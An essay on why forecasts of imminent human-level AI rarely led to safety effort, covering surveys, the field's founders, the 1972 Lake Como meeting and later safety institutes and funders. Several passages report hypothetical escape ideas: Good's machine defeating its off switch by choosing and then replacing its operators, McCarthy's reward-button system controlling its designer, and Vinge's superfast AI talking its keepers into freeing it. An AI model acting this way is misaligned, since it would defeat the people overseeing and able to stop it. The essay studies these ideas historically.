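# Why forecasts of imminent powerful AI so rarely led to work on AI safety

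## Forecasts, safety effort and the steps between them

Since the 1950s, people who build and pay for artificial intelligence have repeatedly said that machines able to match or surpass humans were years or decades away. For most of that time, very few of them worked on making such machines safe. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) found that as late as 2019, only nine of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (0.3%) dealt with AI safety. This looks odd, because someone who expects a machine more capable than any person within a working lifetime seems to have an excellent reason to work out what it will do.

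The weak response to these forecasts may be less odd than it looks. Perhaps the forecasters didn't believe what they said, expected no harm, or saw nothing useful to do. Some people did act. The same count reaches 999 papers in 2026, or 8.3%, with only two of the year's three conferences included. We still need to establish how rare the response was, and among whom.

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AI with a stated level of ability will exist, given as a date or as a probability by a date. The level matters as much as the date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent disagreement about dates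 to people forecasting different things, though a good deal remains when everyone uses the same definition. A timeline can matter even when it is uncertain, since a 10% chance within ten years could be reason enough to act.

Safety effort means people, money, computing power or accepted delay devoted mainly to reducing the risks of AI. The word "mainly" matters because plenty of research makes a system both safer and more useful. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues made the same distinction when they surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defining safety research as research primarily aimed at minimising risks rather than improving what AI systems can do.

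### Counting the effort

Headcount is the easiest measure of safety effort, but it is still rough. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* puts the number of safety researchers worldwide at 1,250 in 2025, against over 17,000 people working at the frontier companies, which train the most capable models. The second figure includes all staff, so the two are not quite comparable. Headcounts also tend to start from a list of self-described safety organisations. This leaves out university researchers who work on the problem under another name, and it can include institutes where only some of the staff work on safety. The conference data suggest that headcounts miss a large part of the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 with retrievable text did.

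Donations can be tracked publicly. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. But the bulletin's full-year estimate for 2026 is rough, because it doubles the first half's increase in a running total on Longview's website. Donations also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

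Computing power is an even worse measure of safety effort. Even the totals are outsiders' estimates. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Splitting such a total between safety and capabilities research is harder still, because one training run can make a model both more obedient and more saleable.

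The conference count is the most systematic source on publications. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 accepted papers and classed 2,328 as safety. The count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, where its compilers warn that much safety work appears. The measured share also depends on how broadly safety is defined. In 2023 the conference share was 1.5%, while *A layman-friendly summary* gives 3.3% of AI publications that year for safety "in a broad sense". Simple oversights can also distort a count. After Finke tallied companies' research posts in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site, which the tally seemed to have skipped.

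How long developers delay their work for safety may be the best measure of their safety effort, because a company that waits loses revenue and market position. It is also the hardest measure to verify, because outsiders rarely know when a product would otherwise have come out and can't easily tell a model held back for testing from one that was late because it didn't work. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous line of work may leave no record of the decision.

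I would not use any of these figures to rank two careful organisations.

 They are good enough to tell a field that spends a few percent of its effort on safety from one that spends half.

### From a forecast to safety work

A forecast alone doesn't tell anyone what to do. As Sarma and colleagues point out, learning that an event has a 20% chance tells a decision-maker little about whether any particular action would change that chance, and two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably draw different conclusions from it. Before a forecast turns into safety work, six things have to hold:

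1. The speaker believes the forecast.
2. The forecast includes danger.
3. Useful work seems possible now.
4. The speaker thinks the work is theirs to do.
5. Competition does not redirect the belief into building.
6. The personal cost is bearable.

It is hard to tell whether researchers believe their forecasts, because they may lose nothing by being wrong. Their actions are better evidence when someone who did not hold the belief would lose a lot by taking them. A researcher who predicts human-level machines within ten years and then bets on it, or reorganises a laboratory around it, probably believes the forecast, while one whose plans would stay the same if the date were fifty years later probably doesn't. Founding an AI company is also strong evidence of belief, so a lack of safety work doesn't by itself show that someone didn't believe the forecast.

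We can mostly tell whether a forecast included danger by reading what the forecaster wrote. A stated low probability of disaster is good evidence that the forecast didn't lead to safety work because the forecaster saw little danger. Silence about danger is weaker evidence, since people may worry in private.

Some people agree that the danger is real but say that nobody can do anything about it yet. We can test whether this is their real reason by seeing whether they start work once somebody publishes a concrete problem. If they find a new reason to wait, something else was stopping them. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act, would lead people to call for more safety work while leaving their own work unchanged.

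When developers compete, a stronger belief that powerful AI is imminent leads them to put more effort into capabilities research, and they explain that a rival would otherwise get there first. Budgets and founding documents can reveal this. Other people are deterred from safety work by what they would personally lose, which shows mainly in when they act. They begin to speak up, or switch fields, once they have tenure, a pension or a grant, even though their views haven't changed.

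People's own accounts of their reasons should be discounted somewhat throughout, because "there is nothing useful to do yet" is more comfortable to say than "it would have hurt my career". Where people's words and actions conflict, their actions deserve more weight.

Safety work can be rare even if most people get past each step. If 60% of people get past each of the six steps, and the steps are independent, about 5% (0.6 to the sixth power) end up doing the work. At 80% per step, the figure is 26%. The steps surely aren't independent, since someone who dreads what the work would do to their career will find it easier to doubt the danger, but the arithmetic is a reason not to expect a single step to explain why so few people did the work.

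### What AI researchers expect

The 2023 survey is the best evidence on what ordinary, rather than famous, AI researchers believe. Grace and colleagues ran it in October 2023 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

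In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents had to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, respondents put the 50% date at 2116. The 2047 figure also depends on how the analysts fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that both steps require judgement.

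Respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that HLMI will exist. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, but 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad.

People who were frightened of AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% when asked about extinction or similar disempowerment. This reply is fairly convincing, but it doesn't make the 5% accurate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Still, a typical AI researcher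 in 2023 reported a substantial chance of catastrophe. Most also wanted society to give safety research more priority, though they did not generally think the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Newer figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in April and May 2026. The paper defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human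 labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave 2047.

That "if so" is easy to miss. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date by which the panel's unconditional probability reaches 50% is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Other groups expect AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, under a definition that includes robotics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The same month, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk also gave a median of 2033 in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, and a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the prominent forecasters that FutureSearch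 (2026) followed, nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

The expert panel's estimates of AI's danger depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In May and June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

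### What the numbers would imply

Put the 2023 survey's medians together and safety work can look like a bargain. There are about 8 billion people. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, times a 5% chance that it then kills everyone, comes to 200 million expected deaths. Now suppose that $1 billion of safety work cuts the risk by a thousandth of itself, from 5% to 4.995%:

8 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 200,000 expected lives saved

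That is $5,000 a life, far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a death.

The inputs are loose. An "extremely bad" outcome need not kill everyone, and the medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. With the expert panel's figures for 2050, counting only the minimum 10% of humanity, the same thousandth would save a life for $25,000 under rapid progress and $125,000 under slow. Those changes are large but they don't overturn the conclusion. The assumed thousandth can. Nothing in the survey supports it, and a believer in both the date and the danger is free to replace it:

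| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 2,000,000 | $500 |
| One thousandth | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 2,000 | $500,000 |
| One millionth | 200 | $5 million |
| None | 0 | No finite price |

So a person can accept every number in the survey and do nothing without contradiction, if they believe that present safety work achieves nothing. But they have to be nearly certain that it is useless, or believe that it does harm. For someone willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the billion is worth spending if it removes more than one two-millionth of the risk, and pessimism about safety research alone doesn't justify an estimate below that.

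The calculation also counts the lives of everyone, but each person receives only a small share of that benefit. Spending the billion dollars lowers any one person's chance of dying in this way by 1 in 40,000, so a selfish researcher could accept the whole calculation and still sensibly let someone else pay.

These claims are hard to test against history because the available samples are biased. Forecasts become famous because they were bold, and often because they failed. A researcher who in 1965 expected powerful AI to take two centuries, or who declined to guess, is much less likely to be quoted. People whose forecasts did lead them into safety work can also be missed, because they become known as safety researchers instead of as AI researchers who made a forecast. Looking only at the famous forecasters can therefore give the impression that belief in imminent AI never leads to safety work.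 The summit survey can give the opposite impression, that it always does, because people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders, as one commenter on the survey observed. A fair rate would have to include everyone who held the belief, even those who never published a date, but the surviving evidence from the field's early decades is mostly the words of its most prominent founders.

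## What the founders of AI predicted and did, 1950 to 1980

Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and John McCarthy made, or reportedly made, forecasts definite enough to compare with what each man did over the following decade. These four men are not a fair sample of their field. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read the original texts and found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no view on how soon machines would reach human level.

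### Simon and Minsky

Simon, an economist and political scientist, built some of the first reasoning programs with Allen Newell. In a 1957 talk he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and write music that critics would value. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

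Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser also quotes the rest of the passage, which people usually leave out. In it, Simon expected comparative advantage to determine how work was divided between machines and people. Suppose a machine does a clerk's work twenty times as fast as a person and a gardener's work twice as fast. As long as machines are scarce, more work gets done if they are used in the office and people do the gardening, even though the machine is better at both jobs. Simon therefore expected people to keep some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unstructured problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. He expected them to do less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that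 did it.

Simon's forecast is milder than it looks. It falls short of HLMI because he thought people would remain the economical choice for some tasks. But it was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

Simon's conduct fits this forecast fairly well. He spent much of the next decade on programs that imitate human problem solving, which led to the book *Human Problem Solving* with Newell in 1972. He also thought about social effects. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) notes that he and Minsky both contributed to a 1964 volume on computing and society. But in 1960 he predicted that jobs would change and people would maintain the machinery, with no hint that they might lose control of it. That expectation gave him much less reason to study control than to study employment.

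Minsky is harder to explain. In 1961, when he was 33 and a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The essay *The Mind of the Machine* quotes a passage in which he also called it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to".

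So the possibility of losing control had occurred to Minsky, though that last clause suggests he wasn't sure it would be a bad thing. He did not make it a research subject, and worked in these years on machine vision, robots and the theory of learning machines. Yet he could change the direction of a field when he thought a problem deserved it. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks cannot do, and according to a history that Muehlhauser cites, money for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing.

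### The disputed article in *Life*

In November 1970 a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, attributed another, much more alarming forecast to Minsky. It quoted him as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. If Minsky said this, he expected superintelligence before 1980 and did nothing to prepare for it.

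Minsky probably didn't say what Darrach quoted him as saying. He denied the quotation as soon as he saw it, wrote a long rebuttal, and called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Others in the article complained too. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Muehlhauser adds some easily checked errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months.

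Minsky may also have been more optimistic in 1970 than he later remembered. He recalled endorsing McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981. It is safer to judge Minsky by the 1967 quotation, which is also bold and which he wrote himself, than by the one in *Life*.

### Good's moving date

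Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, gave dates more often than the other three, and his forecasts included the danger from the start. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which grew out of a lecture at IBM in December 1958, was mainly about how far machines should copy the structure of the brain. In it, Good wrote that a "really useful artificial brain" would more likely than not be built within a century, and that if it was, it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. Such a machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Good wrote that this might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give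 the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is now called the alignment problem.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that it would all happen in 1978. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, which he considered cheap. He wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

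| Year of writing | Good's estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | More probable than not before the century ends | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |

The rows do not describe exactly the same machine, since he wrote about a useful artificial brain in 1959 and an "ultraintelligent machine" by 1965. Even so, his best guess of the date moved sixteen years later in the eight years from 1962 to 1970.

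*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good put the machine's value far above that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He wrote that people might become redundant and that the machine would be useful only if it were docile, and he called these matters "very real and urgent". But the section containing this discussion takes up about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages, and much of it concerns neurons and the price of building them. The rest of the paper is about memory, meaning and groups of brain cells, because Good was trying to work out how to build the machine.

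In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers, which was the closest he came to organising something. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he argued that even a small chance of an early machine was reason enough to start. He wrote that being ready to cut the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose well-paid older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. No such association seems to have existed by 1980, and Good remained a statistician. Of the four men, he saw the danger most clearly, but he gave it only a few pages in each of several papers.

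### McCarthy and the Stanford project

McCarthy gave the field its name in the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal's opening, which the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's reprints, describes a two-month workshop for ten men. One aim was to find out how machines could "improve themselves". None of the proposal's seven research topics is about controlling a machine that improves itself.

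The evidence for McCarthy's best-known forecast is second-hand and dates from 25 years later. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had trained at Stanford, wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy set up Stanford's AI laboratory in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Other evidence makes this account believable. In 1961 McCarthy told John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's sceptical picture of computing was "almost completely false". In 2006 he said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations resembled Simon's and Minsky's.

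The Stanford laboratory spent the decade on reasoning programs, vision and robot arms. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, surveyed the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He reported that the Stanford robot could by then assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws.

By then McCarthy had become much less definite. In April 1972 he told Michie that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that this might take five hundred years or only five. (The earliest version of this remark that Muehlhauser found is from 1977.) He added that it could be dangerous to build a system that improved itself in ways nobody understood. If engineers programmed such a system to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier for it than pleasing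 him. McCarthy preferred to avoid this danger by programming computers from an understanding of intelligence, which he also thought was more likely to succeed. He considered existing self-improving systems too primitive to be dangerous, so he saw no need for anyone to work on the problem yet.

### What the rest of the field thought in 1972

Some of the founders' peers did not share their optimism. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the Dartmouth workshop, asked in 1963 what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over. He answered that the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect.

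The field as a whole was less optimistic before 1980 than the handful of people whom later writers quote. The best evidence on less famous researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Twenty-seven percent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them later (percentages are rounded). The median choice was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected human-level machines in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. The same post counts 63 respondents in the poll and only eleven other known forecasts from before 1980.

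Besides dates for human-level machines, the questionnaire asked when industry would see significant benefits and when AI and brain research would begin to help each other. Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, and few thought it would make that life wither. The questionnaire also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie reports that about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

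He gave no exact figures for that question, and did not report whether the people who expected early dates were also the ones who saw danger. But if 59% expected human-level machines within fifty years, about half saw a more than negligible risk, and the same people answered both questions, then at least 9% held both views. That is about six of the 67, and the true number could be as high as thirty or so. The poll did not define "takeover" or "substantial", so these answers should not be compared with modern estimates of the probability of extinction. But they show that people in the field were familiar with the danger, and that many did not dismiss it.

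In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts could not establish who ran the poll. Powell identifies the poll as a questionnaire that Michie had already used that year at a meeting in Italy about possible threats from intelligent machines.

### Five days on Lake Como

From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como. Michie had spent almost two years arranging the meeting. He brought McCarthy, Cordell Green from Stanford, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox, and researchers from IBM and Mitsubishi. The one outsider was a banker, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, whom Michie invited to give a layman's view. Michie included Good's 1965 paper among those he chose for the meeting. One history of AI says that McCarthy refused to attend, but Powell found from the foundation's files that he attended.

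In his unpublished outline of the discussion, Green listed the group's specific worries: the transfer of decisions from people to machines, "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", help for "political megalomaniacs", and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The group also discussed remedies: procedures for auditing programs, state monitoring of access to large databases, programs that could analyse other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. In the conclusion they then signed, they committed nobody to any action and stated that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

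Powell thinks the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early, since they were happy to make forecasts and name particular dangers. She suspects that funding was a large part of the reason. The mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing AI for the British government, and Michie knew that the report would probably turn funds away from work like his. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats, titled "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By June 1972 "responsibility" in the title had become "implications", and the agenda also included benefits.

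This explanation is plausible for Michie, though the evidence is mostly timing. It works less well for McCarthy, whose funding did not depend on Lighthill. McCarthy had told Michie two months earlier that policy could wait until people knew enough to build the machines, that a working AI would be good at comparing policies, and that the meeting might waste everyone's time. Someone who believes that the fundamental discoveries are still missing, and may be centuries away, has an honest reason to wait. But McCarthy's range began at five years, and waiting is much harder to defend if five years might be right.

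Michie did not want to wait, and after the meeting he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications, although Balfour warned him that the others had shown "rather little support". He tried to bring the group together again on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include it. Of these researchers, Michie is the clearest example of someone whose forecasts led to repeated effort, but little came of it, in large part because his colleagues lacked interest.

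### Bostrom's charge against the pioneers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom charged that the pioneers of AI for the most part never considered that their work might be risky. He wrote that they did not pay even lip service to safety, let alone give it serious thought, though an endnote allows for exceptions such as Norbert Wiener and Good.

Too many of AI's pioneers mentioned its dangers to treat them as exceptions, so Bostrom is wrong that the pioneers gave safety no lip service. Turing in 1951 and Wiener in 1960 warned publicly about machines that people could not control, and Minsky, Shannon and McCarthy all raised the possibility too. About half of those who answered a 1972 survey question about machine takeover saw a real risk.

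Good's argument about the off switch and McCarthy's about the reward button are both good, and researchers still work on versions of them. But neither man spent more than a paragraph or so on his argument, and nobody in the 1970s seems to have built on either.

The charge is strongest if it is about effort. The known efforts from these three decades are a five-day meeting, a request for £4,000, three failed attempts at a second meeting, a proposed association and a proposed course. Neither Muehlhauser nor Powell mentions a laboratory post, project or budget for keeping advanced machines under control. A large project would have been hard to miss, but both could have missed a small one at Stanford or MIT, because Muehlhauser left funding levels out of his study and Powell relied mainly on the Rockefeller Foundation's files and Michie's papers.

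### The retreat from long-range forecasts

Soon after the Lake Como meeting, the forecasts became scarce. Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, and the British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from anything comparable to human thought, and mainly asked experts when particular products would arrive and whether their effects would be desirable. Even Michie, who thought that simple but complete "working models" of intelligence were not far off, postponed discussing how long it would take to get from those models to near-human ability.

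Historians disagree about when optimism about AI faded. Some date the disappointment from 1966, when an official report found no prospect of useful machine translation, while another calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered "explosive growth" and then, a few years later, problems that looked much harder. But the historians Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how difficult human-level AI would be and had become wary of predicting it. Many turned to expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. McCarthy wrote in 1974 that nobody could estimate how far off human-level AI was, because it needed conceptual breakthroughs. In 1977 he said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

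A later search for individuals' published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from the growth of computer power. Muehlhauser found others that the search had missed and expects there are more, but he knows of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts for a date. In 1980, the year by which Good had hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed, few AI researchers were publishing dates.

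## Institutes and funders, 1980 to 2026

The next famous forecast came from outside the laboratories, from Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician who also wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he made his own easier to check by writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

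Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes of the superhuman AI he forecast, and suspected that it might not be the scariest. But he did not think anyone could contain such a machine. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have more than 2,700 years to think for every day that passed for them, and sooner or later it would offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He had little hope for built-in rules either, since rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He recommended better interfaces, chess teams that pair a person with a program, and other ways for computers to make people cleverer. He considered this a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, but it would have done little to make an AI system safe.

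### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was twenty and wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language for an AI that would improve its own design. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article, the project lapsed as the institute gave more attention to "Friendly AI", its name for AI that would reliably be benevolent. The change took a while, and in 2002 one of the institute's two main introductory texts was still titled "Why Work Toward the Singularity".

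The most persistent of the early safety organisations began as a capabilities project. Its founders already expected superintelligence and were trying to speed it up. They turned to safety when they came to think it would go badly unless somebody first worked out how to build it properly.

For years the institute was tiny. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), which a prospective donor compiled from the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009, puts the institute's balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,000. In 2007 three donors, including the investor Peter Thiel with $125,000, gave a total of $323,000, most of what the institute raised from the public that year. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, cost about $102,000. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of almost $119,000, and its savings would not have covered a year's expenses.

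Some of this money paid for work on AI safety in the strict sense, such as papers from 2009 on machine ethics and on arms control in an intelligence explosion. Some also went to work on human rationality. Yudkowsky spent much of the late 2000s writing a long series of essays on the subject, and the institute helped set up Less Wrong, a website for people interested in it.

Besides the institute, a later list of safety organisations contains only two research institutes founded before 2013, one at Oxford (2005) and one at Cambridge (2012), and both also studied other kinds of catastrophe. Donors who wanted advice could get little. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentions several requests for a view on giving to the institute. The writer knew about the issue only from two blogs and from talking to the institute's president.

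The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and grew, but never became large. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. Its remaining assets of $16.5 million would last about three more years at that rate. By 2024 it had turned from most of its technical research to advocacy.

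### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about where the field was heading. Elon Musk then gave the charity $10 million for research grants, about thirty times what the Singularity Institute's three large donors had given in 2007. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the charity awarded about $7 million to 37 of them.

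The offer of funding was a good test of the claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. Researchers had been free to propose safety projects for decades, but few did. Hundreds of proposals arrived within months of the offer. Some teams had probably relabelled work they already wanted to do, and a proposal doesn't prove that the work would succeed. Still, a lack of ideas can't have been the only obstacle.

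That summer, AI risk also dominated a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls that he knew the movement mainly for mosquito nets and animal welfare, and left afraid that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement. He wrote an article saying so, and now thinks he was wrong. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who became a founder of research into the inner workings of neural networks, and Buck Shlegeris, a PayPal programmer who later founded the safety laboratory Redwood Research.

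Matthews chose his examples with hindsight, and some of the people he names only moved into safety work later. He also now works for the movement's largest funder of AI safety. But his examples are people who expected AI to matter enormously and then changed careers because of it, so they are evidence against the idea that such beliefs never lead to action.

### What Open Philanthropy forecast

Matthews works for Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is an unusually good case to study because it published both its staff's forecasts and its grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky claimed that mistaken long timelines had controlled its funding, and asked anyone who knew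 better to correct him.

Shlegeris replied with a 2016 passage by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In it, Karnofsky put the chance of powerful AI before 2036 above 10% and said this belief was important to how seriously he took the risk. Without it, he wrote, Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on AI, but would not have given it such high priority. The passage is valuable evidence because funders rarely explain in advance how a forecast affects their priorities, and it shows that even a low probability influenced funding.

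In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed forecast, often called "Bio Anchors". She was forecasting "transformative AI", software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At current rates of growth that means 20% to 30% a year. Her method had three parts:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
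2. Estimate how fast better methods will reduce that requirement.
3. Find the year in which somebody can afford what remains.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the first part. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One, based on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, gave a median of about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Another, based on all of evolution, gave about 10⁴¹, ten trillion times as many. An anchor in between gave 3 × 10³⁴, and Cotra assumed that this requirement would halve every two years until it had fallen about a thousandfold, to about 3 × 10³¹ in 2040. She weighted the anchors, combined them with a forecast of spending and hardware prices, and got a median of about 2050.

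Yudkowsky considered Cotra's whole exercise invalid, because he saw no reason why the amount of computation evolution used should indicate how much an engineer will need. One defender of her report agreed that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", but thought every other method was worse. Matthew Barnett also defended the report, arguing that Cotra's standard for transformative AI is so demanding that an earlier arrival of AGI would not by itself refute her date. His own median for transformative AI is around 2045.

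Karnofsky's views in 2021 were close to Cotra's. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. By December 2025 he had raised his estimate to more than 50% by about 2031.

### What Open Philanthropy spent

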